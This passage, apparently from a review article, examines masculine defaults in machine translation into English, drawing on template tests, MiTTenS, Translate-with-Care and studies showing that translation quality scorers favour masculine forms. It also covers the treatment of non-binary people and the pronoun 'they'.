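| Llama 2 | 85.3% | 14.7% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 85.6% | 14.4% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 75.2% | 24.8% | 36.7% |

Llama 2 and TowerBase chose the masculine about 85% of the time when there was no clue to gender, and they rarely adjusted when there was one. TowerInstruct did better on both measures, although three quarters of its choices were still masculine. On the ordinary WinoMT sentences, its accuracy was 52.0% for women and 72.9% for men, compared with 22.6% and 78.4% for TowerBase. Manna and colleagues don't know which part of the instruction training caused the difference.

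They also examined the models' attention weights, which indicate how much a model draws on one word while producing another. The weight on "she" or "her" was clearly higher in TowerBase than in Llama 2, although TowerBase's translations were no better. TowerBase may have begun to give the pronoun more weight without this affecting its translations until the instruction training. This evidence is only suggestive, since attention weights can't show what caused a translation.

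The neutral set is the closest of these tests to the Turkish sentence, because neither source specifies the gender. But the 85% figure can't be applied to English, which has a common neutral pronoun, "they", while neutral wording is harder in Italian. The measure also leaves out translations in which the program found no gender, so a neutral Italian wording might not count. And the test doesn't record that a masculine and a feminine translation would both be wrong for a non-binary person whose pronoun is "they".

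Llama 2 is also an old model, released in 2023. Some newer evidence exists, but it too comes from translation out of English. *ConGA* (2026) reports that both language-model systems it covers defaulted to the masculine for people whose gender the English did not specify. In September 2025, Manna and colleagues gave ChatGPT an English sentence that used "she", and it translated "farmer" as the masculine *il contadino*.

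### Scores that favour masculine translations

Developers decide which version of a system to keep by scoring its translations, and the usual scores are poor at detecting a wrong pronoun. If the human translation is "She is a good friend", then "He is a good friend" still matches four words out of five. Savoldi and colleagues add that an ordinary test set can have the same gender imbalance as the training data. In that case, a system may even score higher for overusing "he".

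Newer scoring programs perform quality estimation, which means they predict how good a translation is from the source text and the translation, without a human translation for comparison. Developers also use these scores to filter training data and to choose among candidate translations, so a bias in the scorer could affect the translation system.

In *Watching the Watchers*, Zaranis, Attanasio and colleagues (2024) tested 11 systems that score translations, using translations from English into eight languages with grammatical gender. The English sentences didn't specify gender, and each had two human translations that differed only in gender. Both versions were equally good and should have received the same score, but most systems scored the masculine version higher. Most also scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones.

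Errors were more common for women even when the English sentence stated the gender. The scorer xCOMET XL rated the wrong version higher in 10% of cases overall, but 1.8 times as often for women as for men. When the clue to the gender was in the previous sentence, another scorer, CometKiwi 22, had an error rate of 28% if given that sentence in English and 19% if given its translation. The improvement was mostly for men, and with the translation the scorer made almost seven times as many errors for women as for men.

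Two later studies found much the same:

- Filandrianos, Mastromichalakis and colleagues (2025), in *GAMBIT+*, tested ten scorers on translations from English, Turkish and Finnish into 11 languages with grammatical gender. The masculine version had the advantage overall, especially for jobs such as ships' engineer and plumber. For childcare workers, midwives and fashion models the feminine version scored higher, but by a smaller margin.
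- Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *FairQE*, compared five scorers, some of them newer, on translations from English into six languages. The average score of a feminine translation was between 90% and just under 100% of the score of the masculine one, and never higher.

A difference of 1% or 2% is probably trivial when grading a whole document, but it matters more when a developer sets a cut-off. In an English-to-Italian test by Zaranis and colleagues, a typical cut-off for filtering training data kept 75% of the masculine sentences but only 63% of the feminine ones. In a collection where 70% of the sentences were masculine and the rest feminine, this filter would raise the masculine share to about 74%. A system trained on the filtered text could plausibly learn a slightly stronger masculine default, but Zaranis and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

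They did test the other route, in which a scorer picks the final translation. TowerInstruct produced 50 candidates for each English sentence in six languages, and a scorer chose the best. With greedy decoding, masculine forms led feminine ones by 45.7 points. The gap grew to 46.8 with CometKiwi 22 as the scorer and shrank to 43.5 with a larger version, CometKiwi 23 XXL. These changes are small compared with the original gap, and they go in opposite directions. So a biased scorer can make the default worse, but in this test most of it came from the translation model. *When is more search useful?* (October 2026), a study of this kind of selection, acknowledges that scorers may pass on their bias and leaves the question to future work.

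None of these studies scored English output. Filandrianos and colleagues used Turkish and Finnish sources, but the translations were into languages such as Greek and Arabic. It is therefore still unknown whether scorers rate "He is a good friend" higher than "She is a good friend" as a translation of *O iyi bir arkadaş*. This would be easy to test, since the two English sentences differ by one word.

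### Users the developers did not plan for

Emergent bias depends on who uses the system and what they expect from it. Savoldi and colleagues compare machine translation to products that serve women less well because they were designed around men, such as cars tested with male crash dummies. A developer may never have considered that a woman might translate her own biography, and may learn of the problem only when she complains that the translation refers to her as "he".

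Expectations can also change while the software stays the same. For years, Google Translate gave only the masculine *professore* as the Italian for "professor". In 2018 Google decided to show *professoressa* as well, which Savoldi and colleagues attribute to growing public awareness of how language can make women invisible. Singular "they" may be a similar case for translation into English. A system trained mostly on older text might give "they" a low probability as the pronoun for a friend, even though many users would now consider it the best translation.

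## Tests in which the source leaves gender open

Researchers usually measure the masculine default with a template, a short sentence with one blank. In Hungarian it might be *ő egy ___*, which means "he/she is a ___". They fill the blank with hundreds of occupations, run the sentences through a translation system, and count how many of the translations use "he", "she" or something neutral. They leave out job titles that reveal gender, such as *színésznő* ("actress"), so that nothing in the source sentence indicates which pronoun to use.

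### Template tests from 2018 to 2023

For *Assessing gender bias in machine translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb put 1,019 job titles from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics into sentence templates in 12 languages. In April 2018 they translated the sentences into English with Google Translate. On average, 58.9% of the translations had "he", 11.8% had "she" and 15.9% had a neutral pronoun. In the other 13%, the researchers could not extract a pronoun.

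The averages conceal large differences between source languages. These are six of the 12:

| Source language | "He" | "She" | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | 88.4% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Japanese | 66.9% | 0% | 24.4% |
| Turkish | 62.8% | 2.7% | 18.7% |
| Hungarian | 58.3% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Finnish | 56.6% | 34.4% | 0% |
| Basque | 5.5% | 0.4% | 58.6% |

Finnish and Turkish each have one pronoun for everybody, yet Google Translate used "she" for a third of the Finnish sentences and hardly any of the Turkish ones. A figure for one genderless language therefore doesn't reliably predict the figure for another, even with the same system and the same jobs. The neutral results for Basque may overstate its success, because the Basque template has no pronoun and some of those results may be "it" rather than "they".

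Prates and colleagues also compared the pronouns with US employment figures. Women made up 35.9% of workers on average across the occupations, three times the share of "she". Women held 87% of healthcare support jobs, but "she" appeared in only 25% of those translations. In construction and extraction, "she" appeared in 8.6% of translations, more than women's 3% share of the jobs. The system used "he" most of the time in almost every field, adjusting modestly for the type of work.

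In *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019) tested Korean, which Prates and colleagues had left out. They used 735 occupations and 324 positive or negative descriptions, such as "kind". They put each one into four versions of a sentence, with either an informal pronoun (*kyay*) or a more formal expression (*ku salam*), and with or without a polite ending. They translated the resulting 4,236 sentences with Google Translate and two Korean services, Naver Papago and Kakao.

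Averaged over all the sentences, Google Translate and Papago used "he" about 90% of the time and Kakao 98%. Neutral wording appeared in no more than 0.4% of any group of sentences, even though *ku salam* literally means "the person" and could have been translated neutrally word for word. Google Translate used "she" for 20% of the sentences with the informal *kyay* but for none of those with the more formal *ku salam*. Cho and colleagues suggest that the formal texts in the training data, such as news and technical reports, are more often about men.

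The three services also differed in which jobs they translated with "she". Kakao used it only for a few jobs, mostly in design and nursing, which looks like a strong masculine default. Google Translate used it more often, but for jobs such as hairdresser and fashion designer, so stereotyping accounts for some of its better figure. Papago used "she" for many researchers and engineers, and Cho and colleagues guess that its developers adjusted it to counteract the bias.

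In April 2020, Farkas and Németh used Google Translate to translate 742 Hungarian occupations into English for *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. Google Translate was beginning to offer both "he" and "she" for single Hungarian sentences, so they used its document function, which still gave only one version. The translations used "he" for 79% of the occupations and "she" for 21%. In a study by Prates and colleagues two years earlier, "he" made up 63% of the gendered pronouns in the Hungarian results. The two studies used the same template with different lists of jobs, so the system may not have become worse.

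Farkas and Németh then added an adjective describing the worker. The share of "he" rose to 84% for a "good" worker, 86% for a "very good" one, 90% for a "bad" one and 91% for a "very bad" one. Nearly every pronoun that changed went from "she" to "he". Because the share rose with both positive and negative adjectives, the results suggest that a longer sentence may weaken the association between a job and "she", making the masculine default more likely, but two adjectives are too few to be sure.

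In *ChatGPT Perpetuates Gender Bias in Machine Translation and Ignores Non-Gendered Pronouns* (2023), Ghosh and Caliskan had the free version of ChatGPT translate sentences about 50 common occupations from Bengali into English, repeating the test on ten days. ChatGPT used "he" every time for 29 occupations, including doctor and engineer, and "she" every time for 11, including nurse and therapist. It used "he/she" for six, such as lawyer, and its answers varied for the other four.

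Ghosh and Caliskan ran the same list once in each of five other languages: Persian, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Turkish. "He" appeared for 35 to 39 of the 50 occupations, "she" for 8 to 13, and "he/she" for two or three. "They", which the researchers consider the correct translation, did not appear in the translations from any of the six languages.

A second Bengali test used sentences about someone who gets up, does an activity and goes to work, pairing each of eight activities with each of eight occupations. ChatGPT used "she" for anyone who cooked, cleaned or read a book, whatever their job. It used "she" for a doctor who cooked breakfast, for example, although it always used "he" for a doctor when no activity was mentioned.

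### The Translate-with-Care test

The sentences in a newer test are slightly longer. Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, wrote 3,950 items that each mention a man and a woman and then refer to one of them with a genderless pronoun. Every item exists in Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani, and the task is to translate it into English. There are three types of item:

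- **Reasoning** (1,567 items): the context settles who is meant. Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and one of them wants to be a professional athlete, so the pronoun should be "she".
- **Bias** (1,593 items): nothing settles it, but a stereotype might influence the choice. An aunt and an uncle work in the same office, and one of them is the CEO.
- **Neutrality** (790 items): nothing settles it and no obvious stereotype applies. Laura and Mike go shopping, and one of them buys a hat.

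Zahraei and Emami tested Google Translate, four open translation models and GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0613, from June 2023). GPT-4 got 89.3% of the reasoning items right and Google Translate 55.5%. The open models scored between 22% and 40%, partly because some left out the second half of the sentence. Even GPT-4 could miss a clue that conflicted with a stereotype. In one Indonesian item, the uncle is an astronaut, the aunt is a chef, and one of them often prepares meals in zero gravity. GPT-4 and Google Translate both used "she" for that person, although the zero gravity indicates the uncle.

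Across all three item types, GPT-4's score falls to 36.0% and Google Translate's to 22.2%. These totals are much less informative than they look, because the reference answer for every bias and neutrality item is "one". For example, the reference translation for an item about a Muslim king and a Christian queen ends with "One is helpful and kind."

The scoring must have counted "they" as an error. In the part of the set reserved for testing, GPT-4's accuracy on bias items averaged 2.5% across the six languages, the same as the share of its translations that used "one". Another 14.9% used "they". On neutrality items, accuracy and the share using "one" were both 2.1%.

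Reasoning items make up 40% of the set, so a system that solved all of them and wrote "they" in all the others would score only 40%. GPT-4 scored 36%, close to that maximum, and would have scored about 44% if "they" had been acceptable in the bias and neutrality items. The researchers also retrained a version of one open model on these items, and it scored far higher, largely because it had learned to write "one".

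Zahraei and Emami rejected "they" because it can be plural. That is a reasonable concern here, because after "My daughter and my son are working", "they are tired" seems to describe both children. Some of GPT-4's uses of "they" probably did mean both people, so 44% is an upper limit. But few English speakers would write "one is tired", and "one of them is tired" would have been clearer and more natural.

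The pronoun counts avoid this problem. For the bias items, Google Translate used "he" 75.3% of the time and "she" 19.5%. GPT-4 used "he" 60.2%, "she" 22.3% and "they" 13.0%. The number of times each system wrote "he" for every "she" depended on the subject of the sentence:

| Subject of the sentence | Google Translate | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and authority | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Interests associated with men | 5.4 | 4.8 |
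| Professional success | 4.3 | 3.2 |
| Physical ability | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| Traits associated with women | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Neutrality items | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The last row is the best measure of the masculine default, because in it a man and a woman have gone shopping and either could have bought the hat. GPT-4 still wrote "he" one and a half times as often as "she". The ratio rose to more than four in sentences about leadership, which suggests that stereotyping added to the default. Neither system used "she" more often than "he" even in sentences about kindness, baking and other things associated with women, where stereotyping should have favoured "she".

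One weakness is that two of the systems under test helped to produce the test sentences. GPT-4 wrote most of the English originals, Google Translate translated them into the six languages, and four native speakers then corrected the translations. It is hard to know how this affected the two systems' scores, but it is unlikely to be the only cause of the large gap between leadership and neutrality items.

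### What the right share of "she" would be

All these studies found more "he" than "she", but they use different standards for what an unbiased system would write. For example, a system might translate 1,000 open-gender sentences about workers in an occupation that is 40% women, using "she" in 100 and "he" in 900. Depending on the standard, that result is a large bias, a smaller one or complete failure.

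| Standard | Ideal output | Result for this system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% "she" | "She" is 40 points too low |
| Employment shares | 40% "she" | "She" is 30 points too low |
| No gender | No "he" or "she" | All 1,000 translations are wrong |

Cho and colleagues recommend equal shares of feminine and masculine translations for sentences without context, or neutral pronouns where the language has them. They score a group of sentences as √(*wm* + *n*), where *w*, *m* and *n* are the shares of feminine, masculine and neutral translations. A system that used "she" in 10% of its translations and "he" in the other 90% would score √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. An even split would score 0.5, and neutral wording throughout would score 1. In their Korean test, Google Translate averaged 0.30, Papago 0.25 and Kakao 0.12.

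The usual objection to equal shares is that most occupations don't have equal numbers of men and women. Prates and colleagues assume that a translation system should reflect society's inequality "at most", and count it as biased only if it uses "he" more often than employment figures would justify. Google Translate fails even this lenient standard, so a workforce with more men in it is not enough to explain the system's use of "he". They don't consider employment shares the best possible result, and write that keeping the text neutral would be a valid aim in a language like English, where it is possible.

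Employment figures differ from country to country. Farkas and Németh compared the same translations with both the Hungarian census and US statistics, marking a pronoun as wrong if most workers in the job were of the other gender. The pronoun was wrong for 35% of the occupations by the Hungarian figures and 44% by the US figures. It isn't obvious which country's figures matter more when the text is about Hungarians and the readers are American.

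They also compared the translations with what people believe about jobs. In a survey of 1,000 Hungarian adults, 200 people rated each of 100 occupations as more masculine or more feminine. Google Translate disagreed with public opinion on 20% of the occupations and with the census on 30%. The closer match with opinion makes sense if systems learn from how people write about jobs, which may lag behind who does them. Women fared worse in all three comparisons. By the census figures, two thirds of the occupations with mostly female workers got "he", while 14% of those with mostly male workers got "she".

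Farkas and Németh also noticed that a system that always translates a sentence the same way cannot match employment shares. If 40% of the people in an occupation are women, the system cannot write "she" 40% of the time for *ő egy* plus that job, because it has to choose one pronoun. They therefore compare it with the best system of that kind, which uses the pronoun of the majority. In this example, "he" misrepresents the 40% who are women, and "she" misrepresents the 60% who are men. "He" is the optimal choice with an error of 40, and "she" gets a bias score of (60 − 40) / 40 = 0.5.

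This measure is fairer to the software, but it would give a perfect score to a system that wrote "he" in all 1,000 sentences and a slightly lower score to the one that wrote "she" 100 times. If every occupation had 40% women, a translator that was optimal by this measure would never use "she". The measure can show that a system is worse than it needs to be, given that it must pick one gendered pronoun, but it can't show that the result is acceptable to the women it leaves out.

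The standard without gender avoids this. Ghosh and Caliskan apply it by treating "they" as the correct translation, and Zahraei and Emami apply it with "one". It is also the only one of the three that includes non-binary people, whom a split between women and men leaves out. However, it doesn't measure partial improvement. If the imaginary system went from 10% "she" to 40%, all 1,000 translations would still count as wrong.

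Comparing a system's output with employment shares shows whether it exaggerates existing inequality, and comparing it with equal shares shows which gender it favors. As a standard for translation, leaving gender out is the most convincing, because the source does not specify gender and English can leave it unspecified too. Employment statistics describe a group and do not establish the gender of the person in the sentence. Choosing evenly at random between male and female pronouns would distribute mistakes more fairly, but would still give half of the men and women the wrong pronoun.

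### From templates to ordinary text

A template test shows what a system does when the source gives no clue to gender. It can't show how often such clues are missing from a news article or an email, where an earlier sentence may have mentioned "his wife" or "Ms". The 90% figure for Korean therefore doesn't estimate how many pronouns are masculine, or wrong, in a typical Korean text translated into English.

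The average also depends on the list of jobs. More than a quarter of the job titles that Prates and colleagues used are in production, and "paper goods machine setter" counts as much as "physician", though people write about physicians far more often. A test that weighted each job by how often it appears in real texts could give a higher or lower share of "he".

Even the pronoun in the template can be artificial. Korean speakers normally leave it out when it is clear whom they mean, which is one reason Prates and colleagues did not include Korean. Small changes to the template can also change the pronoun in the English, as Farkas and Németh found when they started the Hungarian sentence with a capital letter or dropped the optional article *egy*.

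Neighbouring sentences can have a larger effect. For *Does AI Reflect Human Behaviour?*, Smacchia, Za and Arenas (2023) wrote 30 Italian sentences about ten jobs, five held mostly by women and five mostly by men. The sentences had no subject or other sign of gender. The researchers used five systems to translate them into English, sometimes one sentence at a time and sometimes together.

GPT-3.5 used "he" in every sentence when it received all 30 at once. When it received them one by one in a single chat, beginning with the jobs held mostly by women, it started with "she" and carried it over to 73% of the sentences about truck drivers, bricklayers and the other jobs held mostly by men. All of those became "he" when the researchers started a new chat for every sentence. For the jobs held mostly by women, Google Translate used "she" in two thirds of the sentences when it translated them one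 by one, but in only one sentence when it translated a document.

A system's score on single-sentence templates may not predict how it translates a page of text, where an early guess about one person's gender can carry over to people it has nothing to do with. Thirty unrelated sentences in a row are not an ordinary page either, but they are closer to one than a single sentence is.

Smacchia and colleagues also had 42 Italian speakers fill in the missing pronouns in English versions of the sentences. For jobs held mostly by men, they chose masculine forms 79% of the time, compared with 94% for the five systems together. For jobs held mostly by women, they chose feminine forms 55% of the time, almost the same as the systems' 54%. Neutral answers made up 7% or 8%. The speakers' guesses were similar to the systems', though somewhat less uniform. The participants were few, mostly young and not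 professional translators. A human translator working on a real text could look for more context or ask the author.

### Newer models and "they"

There seems to be no published test that counts English pronouns in this way for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model with usable figures is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so it is unknown whether the latest models write "they" more often.

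ChatGPT never used "they" in the test by Ghosh and Caliskan, while GPT-4 used it in 13% to 14% of the open items in Translate-with-Care. GPT-4 may have been more likely to leave gender open, but these older results don't establish a trend. Sentences in the first test had one person and those in the second had two, which makes "they" more likely because it could refer to both people. GPT-4 can be compared fairly with Google Translate, which used "they" in less than 1% of the same items.

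The little evidence on dedicated translation systems after 2023 consists of examples. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (2024) includes a June 2023 check in which Google Translate used "she" for the Hungarian *Ő szép* ("he/she is beautiful"). When Savoldi and colleagues checked DeepL and Google Translate in February 2025, both still used "he" for the doctor and "she" for the nurse when translating from Finnish.

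In *Preserving Ambiguity*, Yim (2025) used a Korean novel, *Concerning My Daughter*, to study how different instructions affect the way GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o translate gender-neutral expressions into English. The novel is much more like ordinary text than a template is, but one novel can't represent Korean writing in general, and the newest of the three models dates from 2024.

*Lost in translation?* compares six systems, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, on German sentences deliberately written in gender-fair language. The English translations preserved this intention slightly less well than the Italian ones, which is unexpected because neutral wording is easier in English. The systems didn't necessarily write "he", though. German writers often name both women and men, as in *Lehrerinnen und Lehrer*, and the normal English translation, "teachers", is neutral but no longer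 mentions women.

The 2026 studies mostly concern translation into languages other than English. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tests translation from Basque into Spanish and French and again compares the output with real employment shares. *ConGA* covers translation from English. Neither study shows how often a current model would use "they", because a model can use it only when the target language has such a pronoun.

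## Tests in which the source states the person's gender

When the source states that a person is a woman, as *Es una buena médica* does, translating with "he" is an error. Researchers can therefore mark each pronoun right or wrong and count the errors for women and men separately, without having to decide what share of "she" would be fair.

### The passages in MiTTenS

MiTTenS, the Google test set that includes the doctor example, covers 26 languages, from Spanish and Arabic to Lingala and Assamese. Robinson and colleagues wrote or collected 1,744 passages for translation into English and 1,888 for translation out of English, but ran only the first group through translation systems.

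Each passage for translation into English has about one to ten sentences and only one person whose gender is marked. Any "he" or "she" in the translation should therefore refer to that person, and a program can score the translation by looking for pronouns.

| Type of passage | Number | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic biographies | 640 | Keep the right pronoun over several sentences |
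| Reference to a person mentioned earlier | 390 | Add "he" for a male Polish singer where the Polish has no pronoun |
| Late clue | 252 | Use the end of a Spanish passage to choose a pronoun near the start |
| Gender only in a noun | 222 | Work out from "aunt" that the next pronoun is "her" |
| Gender agreement | 120 | Use endings, as in *empleado doméstico* for a male housekeeper |
| Gendered words | 120 | Use words such as "mother" |

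The biographies are the weakest part of the test. They were originally computer-generated English texts, and Robinson and colleagues used machine translation to produce the versions in other languages. The translation software could have dropped a clue to the person's gender before the test began.

### Late clues and gendered nouns

All seven systems that Robinson and colleagues tested did worst on either the late clues or the nouns.

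In the Spanish sentence *Vino de inmediato cuando se enteró porque es una buena bibliotecaria*, the feminine words come last, but the English translation should begin with "She". If the system only weakly connects those words to the pronoun, a general preference for "he" can lead it to write "He" instead.

Wrongly translating the first clause as "He came right away" makes a second mistake more likely, since the continuation "because he is a good librarian" then fits better than "because she is". The result is fluent and consistent, and "librarian" does not show gender in English, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error.

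In the noun passages, such as the Bengali one about Aunt Sarah, the pronoun does not show gender. A system has to recognise that an aunt is a woman, link the jokes to her, and carry her gender into the next sentence. The translation "Sarah is my aunt. I really like his jokes" fails at one of these steps. An English reader may notice the error, or may assume that "his" refers to someone else.

Some of these passages are easier than the description suggests. The name Sarah is a second clue to the person's gender. In the Oromo version that Robinson and colleagues also give, *Saaraan akkoo kooti. Qoosaa ishee baay'een jaalladha*, the second sentence shows the gender too, because *ishee* means "her" and Oromo has a different word for "his".

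### Overall and worst-case accuracy

In December 2023, Robinson and colleagues tested six general language models and one dedicated translation system, a small version of NLLB-200. They report each system's accuracy on all the passages and on the group where it did worst, with passages grouped by test set, language and gender.

| System | Overall accuracy | Worst group | Worst group as a fraction |
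|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 99.1% | 66.7% | 2/3 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-001) | 99.0% | 71.4% | 5/7 |
| PaLM 2 (text-bison-32k) | 98.4% | 71.4% | 5/7 |
| NLLB-200 | 98.0% | 28.6% | 2/7 |
| Gemini Pro | 97.8% | 71.4% | 5/7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 95.9% | 42.9% | 3/7 |
| Mistral 7B | 92.7% | 14.3% | 1/7 |

GPT-4's overall score amounts to about 16 errors in 1,744 passages. Robinson and colleagues show in a chart, without giving the numbers, how much worse each system did on "she" than on "he". They suggest that the difference may come from how often women and men appear in the training text.

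The overall scores are high partly because the late clues and nouns, which are harder than most of the passages, make up only 27% of the test. The worst-group scores, which look alarming, probably come from very few passages. Six of the seven scores are exact sevenths, which would be unlikely in large groups. The paper does not give the group sizes, but this pattern suggests groups of seven passages, or a small multiple of seven. GPT-4's score of two thirds must come from a group of another size, perhaps only three or six passages.

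The groups for each language are also probably small. Assamese, Bhojpuri, Lingala and Luganda have 108 passages in total, including those for translation out of English, or an average of 27 per language before any division by test set and gender. Lingala was the weakest language for both GPT-4 and Mistral.

In a group of seven, a single passage changes the score by 14 points, and chance alone will make some small groups look bad. A system that has no particular weakness and gets 98% of all passages right would have a slightly better than even chance of scoring 71.4% or lower in at least one of 100 groups of seven. The worst-group results for Gemini Pro and the two versions of PaLM 2 could therefore be mostly bad luck.

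Chance is very unlikely to explain NLLB-200's result, because the same imaginary system would have less than a one in 100,000 chance of scoring 28.6% or lower in any group. NLLB-200 therefore almost certainly has a real weakness somewhere, and Mistral's even lower score suggests that it has one too. The severity of these weaknesses is much less certain. If NLLB-200 got two passages out of seven right, its true accuracy on passages of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 71%.

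It is also unclear which passages were in the worst groups. Robinson and colleagues name each system's weakest language and weakest test set separately, and the two need not overlap. One version of PaLM 2, for example, was weakest in Indonesian and on late clues, but the late-clue passages are in Spanish. So although Mistral was weakest in Lingala and on late clues, its 14.3% is not its accuracy on either. NLLB-200 was weakest in Bengali and on the nouns, so its low score most likely comes from passages like the one about Aunt Sarah.

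### Newer models

By the time Robinson and colleagues published the test in November 2024, the version of Gemini Pro they had used was no longer available. Nobody seems to have published MiTTenS results for a newer model.

The closest later test of translation into English is the set of reasoning items that Zahraei and Emami published in 2025, but they too used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Better evidence of progress comes from translation between other languages. For *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*, Kappl (2025) translated 288 German sentences about clearly male or female workers into seven languages with grammatical gender. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, was the most accurate of six systems in all seven. It kept the worker's gender in 95.8% of the Spanish translations, compared with 66.8% for Google Translate, which turned *die Managerin*, a female manager, into the masculine *el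 gerente*. In Russian, GPT-4o-mini kept the gender in only 55.4%. The true figures may be higher, because the scoring program often failed to identify a gender and counted those translations as wrong.

Translating into English is easier in one respect, since a system only has to get the pronoun right and not the noun. But the newest research still mostly studies translation from English. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (November 2026) uses 1,582 pairs of English sentences to examine how language models use clues to gender. Current models probably make fewer errors on passages like those in MiTTenS than the 2023 models did, but it is unknown whether they still make more errors for women.

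### Hindi sentences that state a friend's gender

*Gender Inflected or Bias Inflicted* describes a 2023 test in which three of four systems translated most women as men, so a high average in MiTTenS does not mean that commercial systems were reliable that year.

The test inserts 1,071 occupations into one Hindi sentence, "I have known him/her for a long time, my friend works as a ...". The Hindi pronoun is the same for everyone, but two other words show the friend's gender. "My" is *mera* for a male friend and *meri* for a female one, and the verb is *karta* or *karti*. Another verb shows the speaker's gender, which is not marked in English, so there are four versions of the sentence for each occupation.

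The table combines the results for male and female speakers. It also gives each system's score on Hindi sentences that leave gender open, using Cho and colleagues' measure, where 1 means neutral wording throughout. The last column gives results for WinoMT-Hindi, whose sentences mention two people.

| System | Female friend became "she" | Male friend became "he" | Open-gender score | WinoMT-Hindi accuracy |
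|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 98% | 94% | 0.69 | 69.0% |
| Microsoft Translator | 18% | 99% | 0.64 | 57.7% |
| Amazon Translate | about 3% | 97% | 0.69 | 49.9% |
| IndicTrans | 1% | 100% | 0.74 | 48.9% |

IndicTrans, an open academic system for Indian languages, scored best when the source left gender open and worst when it stated that the friend was a woman. Someone who chose a system by the first kind of test would have picked the one that misrepresented nearly every woman in the second. A system that is good at avoiding gender when the source leaves it open can still ignore a gender that the source states.

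Averaging the results for women and men would also have hidden the problem. IndicTrans wrote "he" almost every time, so it got the gender of about half of all the friends right, which might look like random guessing.

Google Translate's 98% accuracy shows that the Hindi clues were sufficient. It was slightly more accurate for women than for men, so the masculine default is not inevitable when the source states a person's gender. However, its accuracy fell to 69% on WinoMT-Hindi, where it had to identify which of two people the pronoun referred to. MiTTenS includes only one gendered person per passage, so its scores may overstate accuracy on news articles or letters that mention several people.

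In WinoMT-Hindi, all four systems did about equally well on sentences that fitted an occupational stereotype and sentences that went against one. A strong masculine default would produce this result, since a system that writes "he" for everyone does so whatever the occupation. But the test's stereotypes were based on US employment figures, which may not match what Indian writers associate with women and men.

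The scoring program marked translations that avoided the pronoun as errors. One example was Google Translate's "The secretary asks the mover what to do to help", which is good English and misrepresents nobody. Such translations made up only 3% to 6% of each system's output, so they cannot explain the low scores.

### Translating a passage as a whole

Whether the source states a person's gender can depend on how much text a system receives at once. *Recibió el Premio Nobel* ("received the Nobel Prize") is an open-gender source by itself. If the system also receives the earlier sentences about Marie Curie, the same words are part of a stated-gender source, and "he" is an avoidable error.

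Google released the Translated Wikipedia Biographies test set in June 2021. It covers 126 people, one woman and one man for each combination of nine occupations and seven world regions. Each biography has 8 to 15 connected sentences. Professional translators translated the English originals into Spanish and German. The Spanish versions deliberately leave out many subject pronouns, so a system translating back into English has to get the person's gender from elsewhere in the passage.

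The set also includes 12 rock bands and sports teams to catch systems that add "he" or "she" where neither belongs. It has no non-binary people because Stella and colleagues at Google found too few biographies of them on Wikipedia.

Stella reports that Google's new models, which used context, made 67% fewer gender errors than its previous ones when translating into English. In the translated biography of Curie, the new model used feminine pronouns where the old one had used a series of masculine ones. This is a large improvement, but Stella doesn't give the number of errors before or after. The 67% could be a fall from 30 errors per hundred pronouns to 10, or from three to one.

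A system given the whole passage may not use it. The language models tested with MiTTenS received each passage in full and still made mistakes. A system that translates one sentence at a time might use "he" in one place and "she" in another for the same woman. Translating the whole passage at once makes consistent pronouns more likely, which reduces errors if the first pronoun is right but adds to them if it is wrong.

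Famous people are also an imperfect test of how well language models use context. A model may have learned from its training text that Marie Curie was a woman, and could write "she" without using the previous sentence. Robinson and colleagues used invented people in their biographies partly because language models may have seen Wikipedia biographies during training.

### Errors beyond the pronoun

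Feminine wording in the source can make the English translation worse even when the English needs no gendered pronoun. In *Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Costa-jussà, Andrews and colleagues (2023) used NLLB-200 to translate masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences from 26 languages into English. The model correctly translated the Spanish *Tengo amigos huérfanos* as "I have friends who are orphans", but it translated the feminine *Tengo amigas huérfanas* as "I have friends who are widows".

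The model seems to associate women with widowhood. It usually used masculine forms, but it translated "I have friends who have been widowed" into Spanish with the feminine *amigas*.

The English translations of the masculine versions scored 3.8 points higher on average on a variant of BLEU. The gap was largest for Arabic, at 24 points, while for five languages, including German and Dutch, the feminine versions did about as well or slightly better. *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias* (Tan, Hansanti and colleagues, 2024) found a similar average gap of 3.9 points with a different measure and a much larger set of sentences, though all of them were about "veterans" or "kids". For spoken sentences, *SeamlessM4T* (2023), a paper on a speech and text translation system, reports better results from masculine wording in 16 of 18 languages. Arabic was one of the two exceptions, so the large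 gap in the written test may not apply to Arabic in general.

These scores measure how closely the whole translation matches a human one, not how often a system wrote "he" for a woman. They show that a woman who writes about herself or her female friends may get a less accurate English translation than a man who writes the same thing. Checking the pronouns would not reveal this disadvantage.

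## Evidence on non-binary people

In the tests in the previous section, the correct pronoun is always "she" or "he", so the tests reveal little about non-binary people. Translation can hide these people in three ways, depending on what the source contains.

| Source | Example | Tests of translation into English |
|---|---|---|
| A pronoun that everyone shares | Finnish *Hän on lääkäri* becomes "He is a doctor" | Many |
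| A form that avoids both masculine and feminine | Spanish *Elle es mi amigue* ("They are my friend") becomes "She is my friend" | Hardly any |
| English "they" or a neopronoun | "gave them flowers" becomes German *schenkte ihm Blumen* ("gave him flowers") | Impossible, since English is the source |

The Finnish and German examples are real output from commercial systems. The Spanish one is invented.

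Finnish speakers use *hän* for everyone, so the pronoun doesn't show whether a colleague is non-binary. The template tests that use source sentences that leave gender open cover this case. In Ghosh and Caliskan's test, ChatGPT never used "they" in its translations.

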